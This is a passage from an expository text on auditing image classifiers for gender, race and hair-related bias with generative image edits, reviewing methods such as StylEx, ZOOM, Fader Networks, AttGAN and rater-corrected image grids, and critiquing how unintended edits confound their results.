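The smile test could find only biases that CelebA's labels describe. In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) instead used a program to search the latent space for a direction that changes the classifier's output. People then look at the images to work out which attribute changes along that direction.

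The program generates a series of faces $x_1, \dots, x_N$ along a candidate direction, with six faces per series in their experiments on portraits. It then adjusts the direction to minimise

$$L_V = -\log \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big|f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i)\big|$$

This quantity is low when the classifier's score changes a lot from one face to the next. Minimizing it alone would lead the program to the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty for overlap with the directions of that attribute and any biases the tester already knows about.

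In tests of two classifiers of perceived gender, head pose affected the output. When the program was set to exclude pose, age, glasses and smiles, it found directions that changed the lighting, and others that changed baldness or hair length. Some of the effects were small, such as a fall in the probability of "male" from 1.00 to 0.90.

Their numerical evidence for faces is weaker than the pictures suggest. For each classifier, they chose as a reference the known attribute that affected it most, and measured how closely the discovered direction matched it, with 1 being a perfect match. The four combinations of classifier and generator scored 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space score about 0.035 on average, so only the 0.28 was far above chance. But a low score does not prove that the search failed, because different directions can produce similar visible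 changes.

Li and Xu also asked ten people to name the most obvious change in each series. In three of the four combinations, the most common answer was an attribute the penalty did not cover. In the fourth, it was age, which the penalty should have excluded. Li and Xu suspect that their method had not fully separated age from skin tone. They admit that the direction for lighting also changed beards.

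Leaks are a particular danger here because the search favors any direction that changes the classifier's score. A direction that combines darker lighting with a beard may score higher than one that changes the lighting alone. People inspecting the images are likely to name whichever change is easier to see, even if the other one affected the classifier. The penalty protects only against attributes whose directions the tester already has. It could also hide a real bias, such as one about hair length, if that direction overlaps with the direction for gender. Li and Xu reply that their penalty discourages overlap without forbidding it. They found the hair-length direction in StyleGAN's space $\mathcal{W}$ but not in the more entangled $\mathcal{Z}$.

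In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) instead search the individual channels of StyleSpace. Their system, StylEx, trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with an encoder and gives the generator the classifier's output for each photograph. Training also penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the original photograph and the reconstruction. This makes the generator more likely to reproduce details that the classifier uses, even those too subtle to affect the discriminator much.

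A search procedure called AttFind then raises and lowers each channel in turn and records the average change in the classifier's score. It keeps the channel with the largest effect, sets aside the images that this channel explains, and repeats the search on the rest. Changing up to ten of the selected channels reversed a perceived-gender classifier's answer for 83.2% of 1,000 images, and a perceived-age classifier's answer for 93.9%. When Lang and colleagues left the classifier out of the generator's training, the figures were almost the same, at 82.7% and 93.0%. Including the classifier mattered far more for eye disease, where it raised the figure from 0% to 100%. For faces, an ordinary StyleGAN2 already seems to contain most of what the search needs.

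Given two examples of a StylEx edit, people matched it correctly 96% of the time for the gender classifier and 98% for the age classifier. Every participant used the word "glasses" to describe the age classifier's top channel. But participants were asked for the most prominent change, so their answers could not show whether a fainter one came with it. Lang and colleagues also stress that their edits explain the classifier's behaviour, not the true label. If the classifier rates people as older when they wear glasses, that may be a bias from its training photographs. StylEx does not show which influences are unfair, and many people will find a gender classifier's reliance on beards less troubling than its reliance on lighting.

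StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, and a person has to name each channel. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, avoid both requirements by letting the tester type the attributes. Their method, ZOOM, uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. It compares CLIP's representation of "a face with eyeglasses" with that of "a face", and converts the difference into a direction in StyleSpace. The program then adjusts the strength of the edit to push the classifier towards the opposite answer, with penalties for altering the image's overall structure or the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect. The sensitivity to attribute $i$ is the average size of the resulting change:

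$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)\big|$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the edited image. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out. But this means that artefacts also add to the total, even when they raise the score in some images and lower it in others.

To check for unintended changes, Luo and colleagues edited 1,000 images along each attribute in turn and used CLIP to score how much every attribute on their list had changed. The largest changes were mostly in the attribute being edited. They conclude that the attributes are reasonably well separated.

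The entries off the diagonal are estimates of the leaks $u_j$, so a tester could use such a matrix to correct the results, although Luo and colleagues do not do so. Suppose that a full lipstick edit also removes 0.3 of a beard, and a full beard edit removes 0.4 of the lipstick. The classifier's score rises by 0.095 after the lipstick edit and falls by 0.17 after the beard edit. The true effects $\beta_l$ and $\beta_b$ then satisfy

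$$\beta_l - 0.3\,\beta_b = 0.095$$

$$\beta_b - 0.4\,\beta_l = -0.17$$

The solution is $\beta_l = 0.05$ and $\beta_b = -0.15$, so nearly half of the apparent lipstick effect came from beards. This correction works only if the matrix includes every feature that matters and measures each one correctly. CLIP's measurements are questionable because CLIP also guides the edits. If it associates lipstick with long hair, the edit may lengthen the hair, and the longer hair may raise CLIP's lipstick score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume CLIP is unbiased. In later tests of gender classifiers, people measured the changes instead.

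The best evidence for ZOOM comes from classifiers with a known bias. Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on 10,000 images of young people with bangs (a fringe) and 10,000 of older people without them, but only 100 of each of the other two combinations. ZOOM correctly ranked bangs as the strongest influence on the classifier. It also detected the bias in other classifiers the team had skewed this way. These biases were extreme (99% of the young people in the age classifier's training set had bangs), so the test does not show how well ZOOM would identify a weak one.

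The team repeated the test of the age classifier with AttGAN, a conditional generator that learned 15 attributes from CelebA's labels. Bangs again ranked first, but the classifier appeared less sensitive to the other attributes than it had with ZOOM. Luo and colleagues think this is because training with labels separates the attributes better. If so, some of the weaker influences that ZOOM reported probably arose because editing one attribute also changed others. However, adding an attribute to AttGAN requires new labels and retraining, whereas ZOOM needs only another phrase.

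## Generators that take the attribute as an input: Fader Networks and a test of commercial image labelling

AttGAN is a conditional generator, which takes the desired attribute values as a separate input. To make a face blond, the tester enters the photograph and sets the "blond" input to 1, without searching for a direction in latent space. But conditional generators learn from the same photographs as other GANs, with the same correlations between attributes, so changing one input can still change other attributes. A 2020 test of four commercial image-labelling services used a conditional generator called a Fader Network to vary gender and race, so its edits may also have changed other attributes.

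### Hiding the attribute from the encoding

*Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) trains three networks together. An encoder $E$ compresses a photograph $x$ into a list of 2,048 numbers. A decoder $G$, which acts as the generator, redraws the photograph from this encoding and the attribute labels $y$, each 0 or 1. With only these two networks, the decoder learns to ignore the labels, because the encoding already contains the hair colour and everything else it needs. The third network, an adversary, therefore learns to predict the labels from the encoding, and the encoder is trained to make this impossible. The decoder then has to take the attribute from the label.

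The adversary learns to minimise $-\log P(y \mid E(x))$, where $P$ is the probability it assigns to the correct labels. The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\lVert G(E(x), y) - x \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \log P(1 - y \mid E(x))$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the redrawn picture is from the photograph. The other term is small when the adversary confidently predicts the wrong labels. A large $\lambda$ removes so much information from the encoding that the pictures blur, while a small one leaves the attribute in the encoding, so changing the label has little effect. Lample and colleagues started with $\lambda = 0$ and raised it to 0.0001 over 500,000 training steps.

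To edit a photograph, the program encodes it and gives the decoder a different label. The decoder also accepts label values between 0 and 1, which work like the sliders, or faders, on a mixing desk. The encoder and decoder train together on real photographs, so editing needs no separate inversion step. A Fader Network is not strictly a GAN, since it has no discriminator that classifies pictures as real or generated.

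Lample and colleagues asked people whether the pictures were real photographs, and whether they showed the intended attribute:

| Attribute | Reconstructions judged real | Edited pictures judged real | Edited pictures showing the intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open or closed | 88.4% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| Smile | 75.2% | 31.4% | 97.1% |
| Glasses | 78.8% | 45.3% | 76.6% |

The reconstructions did fairly well compared with real photographs, about 90% of which people judged to be real. Editing the smile or the glasses made the pictures much less convincing, even at 64 by 64 pixels, where many flaws are hard to see. The edits were still far better than those of IcGAN, an earlier conditional generator whose edits were judged to be real at most 23% of the time. The study did not measure whether the edits changed other attributes or the person's identity.

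### StarGAN and AttGAN check the edited picture

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, do without a separate encoding. Their generator takes a photograph $x$ and a target label $c$, and returns the edited picture $G(x, c)$. The discriminator also classifies attributes, and an attribute classification loss penalises the generator when the edited picture does not show the target. To preserve the rest of the face, the generator must then turn the picture back using the original label $c'$. The cycle-consistency loss measures what the round trip has altered:

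$$\lVert x - G(G(x, c), c') \rVert_1$$

In a comparison of four methods, 146 raters chose StarGAN's hair-colour edit as the best 66.2% of the time, against 20.0% for the runner-up, CycleGAN. But the cycle loss does not penalise side effects that the reverse edit undoes. If turning hair blond also lengthens it, and turning it dark again restores the original length, the loss is zero.

AttGAN, by He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), keeps the encoder but drops the adversary. They argue that hiding attributes removes too much information from the encoding. They train the decoder to reproduce the photograph when given the original labels. For new labels, they use a classification loss to check that the output matches, and a discriminator scores its realism. Removing the reconstruction loss changed people's identities, and adding the Fader Network's adversary changed the shapes of noses and mouths.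 As measured by a classifier trained on CelebA, AttGAN altered the other attributes less often than Fader Networks did, but slightly more often than StarGAN.

### Why a separate input does not isolate the edit

The two-number example from earlier shows how a Fader Network can satisfy both of its losses and still make an entangled edit. Blondness is $b = z_1$, and feminine appearance is $g = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$. Suppose the encoder stores only $z_2$, and the decoder receives $b$ as its label. The adversary learns nothing about blondness from $z_2$, because the two are independent. The decoder can still reproduce every face perfectly by drawing

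$$g = 0.6\,b + 0.8\,z_2$$

If the tester raises $b$ by 2, $g$ rises by 1.2, as it did with the uncorrected latent direction. The encoder could prevent this by storing $g$ itself, but $g$ is correlated with $b$, so the adversary could use it to predict hair colour. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards the entangled solution.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) gives each attribute its own part of the encoding and requires the parts to be independent only among images that share the same value of an attribute, such as blond faces. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) proves that even this weaker requirement loses information when unlabelled variants within an attribute are correlated, as might be the case if particular shades of blond are more common among women.

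The tester can also give the decoder a label for $g$ and hold it fixed. This works in the example if the label is exact and the training photographs include enough different combinations. CelebA's labels are only yes or no, so "woman" does not specify how much makeup to draw, and the decoder may still infer that from the hair colour.

When two labels nearly always occur together, the decoder can learn to use one of them to control both features. Blond men are so rare in CelebA that if the decoder drew a woman whenever the "blond" input was 1, whatever the "male" input, it would get the sex wrong in fewer than 1% of training photographs. This would barely raise the reconstruction loss. AttGAN's classification loss protects better against this error because it penalizes a blond edit of a man that no longer looks male, but it covers only the attributes included in it.

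In *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*, Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019) found that AttGAN also changed features that none of its thirteen labels covers, including hair length, eye colour and makeup. Its "blond" input also produced long hair and blue eyes, and turning down its "male" input added makeup and long hair. STGAN, a later model that receives only the difference between the old and new labels, also turned eyes blue but did not lengthen the hair. Raising "male" and "blond" together sometimes produced even more long blond hair, although one might expect "male" to counteract it.

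These findings come from example pictures, some made with inputs at twice their normal strength, so ordinary edits may alter other attributes less. In examples from He and colleagues, AttGAN adds moustaches to women who otherwise keep their feminine appearance, whereas in those from Prabhu and colleagues, a moustache also made young or less masculine faces look older and more rugged. With so few pictures, it is hard to tell how common either result is. Pernuš and colleagues found that AttGAN and STGAN often handled entangled attributes poorly, especially grey hair.

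### A test of four labelling services

*Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) adapted a Fader Network to test Google Vision, Amazon Rekognition, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Clarifai. These services return labels for what they detect in a picture, such as "nurse" or "engineer". Outsiders cannot inspect the models or their training photographs.

The researchers searched Google Images for 129 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, adding words such as "female" or "Hispanic" to get a wider range of people. They collected 64,500 photographs and made more than 300,000 edited pictures from them. They trained one network to change gender and another to change race on a scale from Black to White.

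They added two safeguards against unintended changes. A face parser marked the facial skin, and they pasted only that region of the edited face back into the photograph, so the hair, clothes and background stayed the same. They also trained the network with extra inputs for attributes that may correlate with gender or race, such as smiling and age, and held these fixed during the edit. This second safeguard is the same remedy as giving the decoder a label for $g$, and like projection it protects only labelled attributes. Fader Networks produce blurry pictures when they handle several attributes at once, according to He and colleagues.

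Each photograph gave seven versions for gender, with levels from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine), or five for race, from −2 (Black) to 2 (White). For each label, let $y_k$ be the share of pictures at level $k$ for which the service returned it, and $y_c$ the share at the middle level, 0. Joo and Kärkkäinen computed

$$z_k = \frac{y_k}{y_c}$$

and fitted a straight line through the values of $z_k$. The slope of this line is their measure of sensitivity. Clarifai's "secretary" had a slope of −0.273 for gender. If the line passes through 1 at the middle level, the label appeared about 1.5 times as often on the most feminine faces as on the neutral ones, and less than half as often on the most masculine.

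Dividing by $y_c$ makes common and rare labels comparable, but it hides how many people an effect involves. A label that rises from 20% to 30% of pictures has the same slope as one that rises from 0.02% to 0.03%.

### The labels that moved

Many occupation labels followed familiar stereotypes. These are the strongest shifts for each service:

| Service | More frequent on feminine faces | More frequent on masculine faces |
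|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Secretary (−0.273), receptionist (−0.268) | Film director (0.342), machinist (0.192) |
| Google | Fashion model (−0.262), model (−0.261) | Blue-collar worker (0.056), spokesperson (0.040) |
| IBM | Anchorperson (−0.213), television reporter (−0.155) | Scientist (0.254), sociologist (0.213) |
| Amazon | Nurse (−0.031) | Attorney (0.113), executive (0.055) |

Google and IBM also returned "nurse" more often for feminine faces, and Clarifai returned "scientist" more often for masculine ones. Some results went against the stereotype. For example, IBM returned "laborer" and "workman" slightly more often for feminine faces.

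Joo and Kärkkäinen suggest that the services learned these associations from pictures on the web. In their Google search results, 86% of the nurses were women and 86% of the software developers were men. The explanation is plausible, but they could not check it without access to the services' training data.

They conclude that the services generally responded less to race than to gender. Counting the labels in their results shows how much this varies by service:

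| Service | Labels that moved with gender | Labels that moved with race |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 7 | 1 |
| IBM | 39 | 17 |
| Clarifai | 19 | 18 |

For Clarifai the numbers are almost equal, although its slopes for race were smaller, at 0.09 or less. The steepest slope in the whole study (−0.69) was for race, with IBM returning "woman orator" far more often for faces edited to look Black. IBM also returned "President of the U.S." (−0.367) and "first lady" (−0.323) more often for these faces, perhaps because its training data included many photographs of Barack and Michelle Obama, in which case these shifts would reflect two famous people more than a stereotype.

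The number of levels may also have affected the counts. To count, a label had to be significant at $p < 0.001$. If the regression used one average per level, as the formula suggests, this required a correlation between level and frequency of at least 0.95 for the seven levels of gender, but 0.99 for the five levels of race. An equally strong effect would therefore have been less likely to count for race. The scales are not comparable either, because the size of the change in one unit of gender or race depends on what each network learned. A fair comparison would need people to judge how visible each change was.

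### Extreme levels, untouched hair and estimated race labels

The training labels ranged only from −1 to 1, so the decoder had to extrapolate to reach −2 and 2. If the seven gender levels are equally spaced, four of them lie outside the training range. These outer levels also have the most influence on the fitted slope. If the response is linear, each level's contribution to the slope grows with the square of its distance from the middle, so the levels outside the training range account for 93% of the slope for gender and 80% for race.

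Joo and Kärkkäinen describe the extrapolated pictures as natural and plausible but report no measurement of this. Artefacts that grow equally towards both ends would cancel out of the slope, but an unintended change that runs in one direction, such as makeup that increases as the face becomes more feminine, would affect it. Refitting the slope using only the levels between −1 and 1 would be a simple way to check whether the extrapolated pictures affect the result.

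Leaving the hair untouched prevents one unintended change but creates unusual combinations. Editing a photograph of a long-haired woman can produce a masculine face with long hair, often above a woman's clothes. A labelling service may assign labels to such a picture with lower confidence simply because it is unusual.

This could produce a false slope. Since most photographs of nurses show women, most of the odd combinations would be at the masculine end of the scale. The label "nurse" could then become rarer there even if the service did not associate nursing with either sex. Fitting separate slopes for photographs of women and of men would help, because in photographs of men the odd combinations are at the feminine end. Because the hair and clothes are kept, the test also measures only the effect of gender cues in the face, which may be much smaller than the effect of a person's whole appearance.

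The race network may also have learned to change more than race because of its training data. CelebA has no race labels and contains mostly White people, so Joo and Kärkkäinen added photographs of celebrities that they found by name and ethnicity. They used another classifier to estimate each person's race and checked the less certain cases by hand, so the network learned from any mistakes the classifier made confidently. If the classifier relied partly on lighting, for example, the race input could change the lighting too. It could also change sharpness or colour if the added photographs differed from CelebA's in those ways.

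Clarifai applied the labels "cheerful" and "happiness" more often as faces were edited to look Black. Either Clarifai labels the same expression differently by race, or the edit slightly changed the expression despite the safeguard. The slopes are consistent with both explanations.

Instead of a race label, the generator in *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Atapour Abarghouei and colleagues, 2024) takes separate inputs for skin colour, hair colour and the shapes of the eyes, nose and mouth. Yucer and colleagues measured skin and hair colour directly from the pixels, as brightness, saturation and redness. A tester could use such a generator to darken the skin without asking for a different nose, and would not have to treat race as a single feature, the practice Kohler-Hausmann objects to. But skin brightness also depends on lighting, so Yucer and colleagues removed pictures with strong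 shadows. The shape inputs still rely on annotators' opinions, because they come from networks trained on CelebA labels such as "Big Nose".

### What has changed since 2020

The slopes apply to the services as they were when Joo and Kärkkäinen tested them. IBM discontinued Watson Visual Recognition and ended support on 1 December 2021, so more than half of the labels counted above came from a service that no longer exists. Google stopped labelling people as "man" or "woman" in February 2020 (The Next Web, *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias*, 2020). Its reason, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". Removing these two labels would not by itself stop a model from returning "nurse" more often for feminine faces.

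Later tests of this kind examine vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) used generated pictures of people in various occupations. People checked 1,200 of these pictures and found that 90.8% showed the intended occupation, gender and race.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* is closer to the 2020 design. The researchers took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used a text-driven editor to make ten versions of each face, covering five racial groups and two genders. When asked to guess a person's salary from the picture, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL gave higher figures for men. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly the same answer every time.

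The researchers also checked for two faults that could have affected the 2020 test: changes in expression and mismatches between face and body. In 12.1% of the edited pictures, the expression differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. Removing these pictures hardly changed which groups the models rated as safer to approach. To check for mismatches, the researchers compared pictures whose edited gender matched the original person's with pictures where it did not. Men's estimated salaries were 11.2% higher than women's in the matching pictures and 14.8% higher in the others, so mismatches alone cannot explain the gap. However, the matching pictures of men and women come from different photographs, so clothes and pose are no longer held constant.

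In another task, the models saw a face and a short biography and recommended a salary. Gender usually affected the recommendation less than race did, the reverse of what Joo and Kärkkäinen found, and some models recommended much lower salaries for chief executives who were not White. This does not contradict the 2020 result, because the systems and questions were different, but a weak response to race in one kind of task is not evidence of a weak response in another.

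## Using human raters to correct for unintended changes: tests of gender classifiers and face recognition

The editing methods described so far try to prevent unintended changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that some will occur, so they pay people to rate every finished picture and use the ratings to work out which features affect the classifier's errors. Their finding that short hair raises a gender classifier's error rate for women, while skin colour has little effect, depends on this correction. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, took the same approach to face recognition, where an edit can make the face look like a different person.

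### Grids of eight matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 random faces with a StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ. They had people rate the faces, because a classifier's labels could contain the same correlations that the test should expose. From these ratings they fitted a direction for each attribute in the generator's intermediate latent space, then used projection to remove the overlap between directions. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. In their example images, projection removed that side effect.

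Each grid starts from a random code. The program moves this code to a point $w_0$ that is neutral in skin colour, hair length and gender at once. To find it, the program projects the code onto the three boundaries in turn and repeats the cycle, which took fewer than 50 rounds. It then steps away from the neutral point along all three directions:

$$w = w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{c_k}{v_k \cdot n_k}\, v_k$$

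Here $n_k$ is the normal to the boundary for attribute $k$, $v_k$ is the corrected direction scaled to length 1, and $c_k$ is the desired distance from the boundary. Dividing by $v_k \cdot n_k$ lengthens the step to make up for the projection.

Each grid has $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ faces, one for each combination of skin tone (pale or dark), hair length (short or medium) and gender (male or female). The team made 1,000 grids, or 8,000 images. Because the hair only reaches medium length, the grids contain few women with very long hair and provide little evidence about how a classifier treats such women.

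### People decide what each picture shows

Raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk scored each image for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake it looked. Five people answered each question about each image. They gave 520,000 answers in total, including those for the 5,000 faces used to find the directions. Collecting the answers took about ten hours and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents each.

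The raters' judgement overrides the generator's intended output. In one grid, the generator was meant to produce a woman's face but people saw a man, so the team counted the face as male, and a classifier that answers "male" is correct. Without the ratings, the tester would have counted that answer as a classifier error, when it was the edit that had failed. The raters agreed fairly well. For most attributes, the typical spread of the five scores for an image was about a tenth of the scale, less than the distance between neighbouring answers.

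The team then removed images that looked fake to the raters or had middling scores for gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713. They also removed children and teenagers, to match the adults in the parliament portraits, which left 5,335.

By this point, a third of the images had been lost, which undid much of the matching. If the losses had been random, only about 4% of the grids would still have had all eight faces. The real share is probably higher, since one bad starting code can spoil a whole grid. But the final analysis pools all the remaining images and ignores which grid each came from. Comparing faces only with others from their own grid would have made better use of the design.

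Removing faces of ambiguous gender may also have weakened the result for hair. Short-haired women are more likely than long-haired women to look ambiguous, so the short-haired women who remained were easy for people to recognise as women. The classifiers may do worse on short-haired women in general than on this group.

### Regression on everything the raters scored

Let $e_i$ be the classifier's error on image $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the raters saw property $j$ in that image, such as short hair, and 0 otherwise. The simplest version of the correction is a linear regression:

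$$e_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the error changes when property $j$ changes and every other rated property stays the same. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the error that the ratings do not explain. If an edit that lengthens hair also adds makeup, the regression can still separate their effects, as long as some long-haired faces have no makeup and some short-haired faces have it.

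Balakrishnan and colleagues give three conditions for reading $\beta_j$ as a causal effect. A linear model has to fit the data reasonably well. It has to include every relevant attribute, because a confounder that nobody rated would distort the coefficients. It also has to leave out any attribute that property $j$ itself influences. For example, if longer hair makes raters more likely to report makeup, a model that includes makeup would attribute part of the effect of hair to makeup.

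The last two conditions conflict, because adding ratings protects against hidden confounders but makes it more likely that one of the ratings is a consequence of the attribute under test. Perceived gender is a difficult case, since people judge gender partly by hair. This rating is an input to the regression and also defines which answers count as errors.

Because the error lies between 0 and 1, the team actually used logistic regression, in which the coefficients add up to the logarithm of the odds of an error:

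$$\log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$$

An increase of 0.7 on this scale roughly doubles the odds, which would raise an error rate of 10% to about 18%. The model had 17 inputs, one for each level of each attribute, so "short hair" and "long hair" have separate coefficients. The effect of changing one into the other is the difference between those coefficients.

The model assumes that each attribute has the same effect on everyone, which is doubtful for gender cues. If a classifier treats long hair as a sign of being female, long hair should reduce its errors on women and increase its errors on men. These invented error rates show what could happen:

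| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 10% |
| Men | 2% | 22% |
| Average | 16% | 16% |

This classifier relies heavily on hair, but if the groups were equal in size, the regression would show no effect of hair length. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes do not act independently, and also report errors separately for each combination of gender, hair length and skin colour. Fitting separate hair coefficients for women and men would have addressed the problem directly.

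### Parliament portraits and grids give different answers

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, introduced in the 2018 study *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was the first test collection of real photographs to balance both gender and skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women because the classifiers themselves respond to skin colour and gender. This is a causal claim, so the grids can test it.

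Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers of the same design, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a collection assembled to reduce such imbalances. They gave both classifiers equal numbers of men and women during training. The portraits and the grids gave different results:

| | Parliament portraits | Image grids |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More errors on women | More errors on women |
| Skin colour | Far more errors on dark-skinned women | No consistent effect |
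| Hair length, women | Too few light-skinned women with short hair to compare | More errors with short hair |
| Hair length, men | Too few men with long hair to compare | Little difference |

In the regression, facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and makeup. Balakrishnan and colleagues show in the published version of the study that the coefficients for dark and light skin were the smallest of all 17.

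Both classifiers also tended to make fewer errors on young and middle-aged adults than on other age groups. Before the team removed the children, the classifier trained on CelebA often labelled baby boys and small boys as female. The balance of errors between the sexes also depends on the cut-off, the score at which the classifier switches its answer. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, most of the errors were on women, but a cut-off of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. Part of the gap in errors between women and men may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off.

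The team ran its own classifiers on the grids, not the commercial ones from 2017, so the results do not prove that the commercial classifiers ignored skin colour. The team used its own so that others could repeat the test, since companies can change a product without notice. The hair explanation applies to the commercial systems only if similar errors on the portraits had similar causes.

The dark-skinned women in the benchmark mostly sit in African parliaments and the light-skinned women in Scandinavian ones, so the two groups may differ in face shape, makeup and style of photography as well as in skin and hair. The grids are good evidence that darkening the skin alone has little effect on these two classifiers, but they cannot rule out an effect of facial structure.

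### Beards that come with longer hair

In the grids, longer hair did not raise the error rate for men, although a classifier that uses hair to recognise women should mistake some long-haired men for women. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the generator often added a beard when they lengthened a man's hair, which likely explains the result. They suspect that the beards come from the training photographs, in which long-haired men tend to have facial hair, or from the editing method itself.

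A beard is strong evidence that a face is male, so it can offset the effect of the hair. In this invented example, longer hair raises the error rate by eight percentage points and a beard lowers it by ten:

| Men | Share with a beard | Errors without a beard | Errors with a beard | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 10% | 12% | 2% | 11% |
| Longer hair | 90% | 20% | 10% | 11% |

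Comparing only men without beards, or only men with beards, shows the eight-point difference for hair length, which does not appear in the overall figures. Regression makes this kind of comparison, and it is possible here only because people rated facial hair. It also requires enough men without the usual pairing of long hair and a beard. If the generator gave a beard to every long-haired man, no statistical method could separate the effects of the two features.

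The correction in the real study is less complete than in this example. The regression treated a light beard as no beard, so it would not correct for stubble that appears with longer hair. It also used a single pair of hair coefficients for both sexes, and women's errors could dominate those estimates. The study therefore does not show how having long hair affects these classifiers' errors on men. Fitting the regression to the men alone, with finer beard ratings, might answer this without new images.

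### Earrings that nobody rated

After collecting the ratings, the team noticed that editing images of dark-skinned men to look like women tended to add earrings. They had not asked the raters about earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them.

This hidden confounder could affect the main result. If earrings make the classifiers more likely to label a face female, the added earrings would help them label dark-skinned women correctly. The test could then hide a real difficulty with dark-skinned women, and skin colour would seem not to matter. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the earrings might make the classifiers do disproportionately well on this group, but they do not report how many faces gained them. If the number was small, the averages would hardly change.

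Raters could still score earrings on the existing images. At the rate the team paid, five ratings for each of the 5,335 images would cost about $320. The team could then add earrings to the regression and project them out of the gender direction when making new grids. Balakrishnan and colleagues see it as an advantage of the method that testers can correct for an unintended change as soon as someone notices it, though changes that no one notices remain uncorrected.

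Whether earrings are a fault in the edit is also debatable. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that earrings may be part of what makes a face look female in some cultures. A tester who wants to know how the classifier treats women as they usually appear may prefer to leave the earrings in.

### Measuring harm and finding its cause

The portraits and the grids can both be right. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 25% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. In a population where 70% of dark-skinned women and 10% of light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates are

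$$0.7 \times 25\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 19\%$$

for dark-skinned women and

$$0.1 \times 25\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 7\%$$

for light-skinned women. Skin colour has no effect of its own, yet dark-skinned women experience almost three times as many errors.

The 19% and 7% figures matter most to someone deciding whether to use this classifier, because holding hair length constant could make the harm look smaller than it is. If Black women more often wear their hair short, a classifier that fails on short-haired women discriminates against Black women in practice. Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies, since hairstyles are part of what gives racial categories their social meaning.

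An engineer who wants to repair the classifier needs to know what causes its errors. Adding photographs of dark-skinned women to the training set might reduce the errors, but mainly because many of those women would have short hair. If the new photographs showed dark-skinned women with long hair, the errors could remain.

Knowing what causes a classifier's errors also helps to predict its error rates in other populations. The parliament portraits show middle-aged Scandinavians and Africans, so error rates measured on them may not hold for other groups. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that causal effects do carry over, because they are properties of the classifier. A tester could combine these effects with the share of each hairstyle in a new population, as in the calculation above, to predict the error rate there. The prediction, which can be checked only on real photographs, assumes that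 the classifier reacts to real hair as it does to generated hair, and that the test covered every attribute that differs between the populations.

### When an edit may change who the person is

Face recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person. The systems that Liang and colleagues tested convert each photograph into a list of numbers, $f_A$ or $f_B$, and measure how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

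$$\text{similarity} = \frac{f_A \cdot f_B}{\lVert f_A \rVert\, \lVert f_B \rVert}$$

A face recognition system treats two photographs as a match if their similarity is above a threshold. A false match occurs when the photographs show different people. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but increases false non-matches, in which the system rejects two photographs of the same person.

Editing a face can make it unclear whether a face recognition system has made an error. To test whether a system recognises someone who has aged, the tester makes the face older and checks whether the system still finds a match. If the edit also changes the shape of the nose, the result may look like a different person, and a system that rejects the pair is right to do so. The tester can't use records to check whether the identity changed, because the face was generated and doesn't belong to a real person.

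Liang and colleagues had people judge their generated faces. They used EG3D, a GAN that can turn a generated head to a chosen angle, and sampled 100,000 faces to find directions for gender and for three racial groups (White, Black and East Asian). A classifier labeled the faces by gender and race, so its mistakes could affect the directions. Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided this risk.

From 1,000 random starting faces, the team kept 100 that were realistic and different from one another. They turned each into six versions, one for every combination of race and gender. They then made 16 variations of each of these 600 faces, four each in pose, lighting, age and expression. Including the 600 faces themselves, this gave 10,200 images, all on a white background so that only the head could influence the result.

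The team formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Pairing each of the 600 faces with its 16 variations gives only 9,600 pairs, so the 12,000 probably include each original face paired with itself four times. These pairs are trivially easy to match, but every group has the same number of them.

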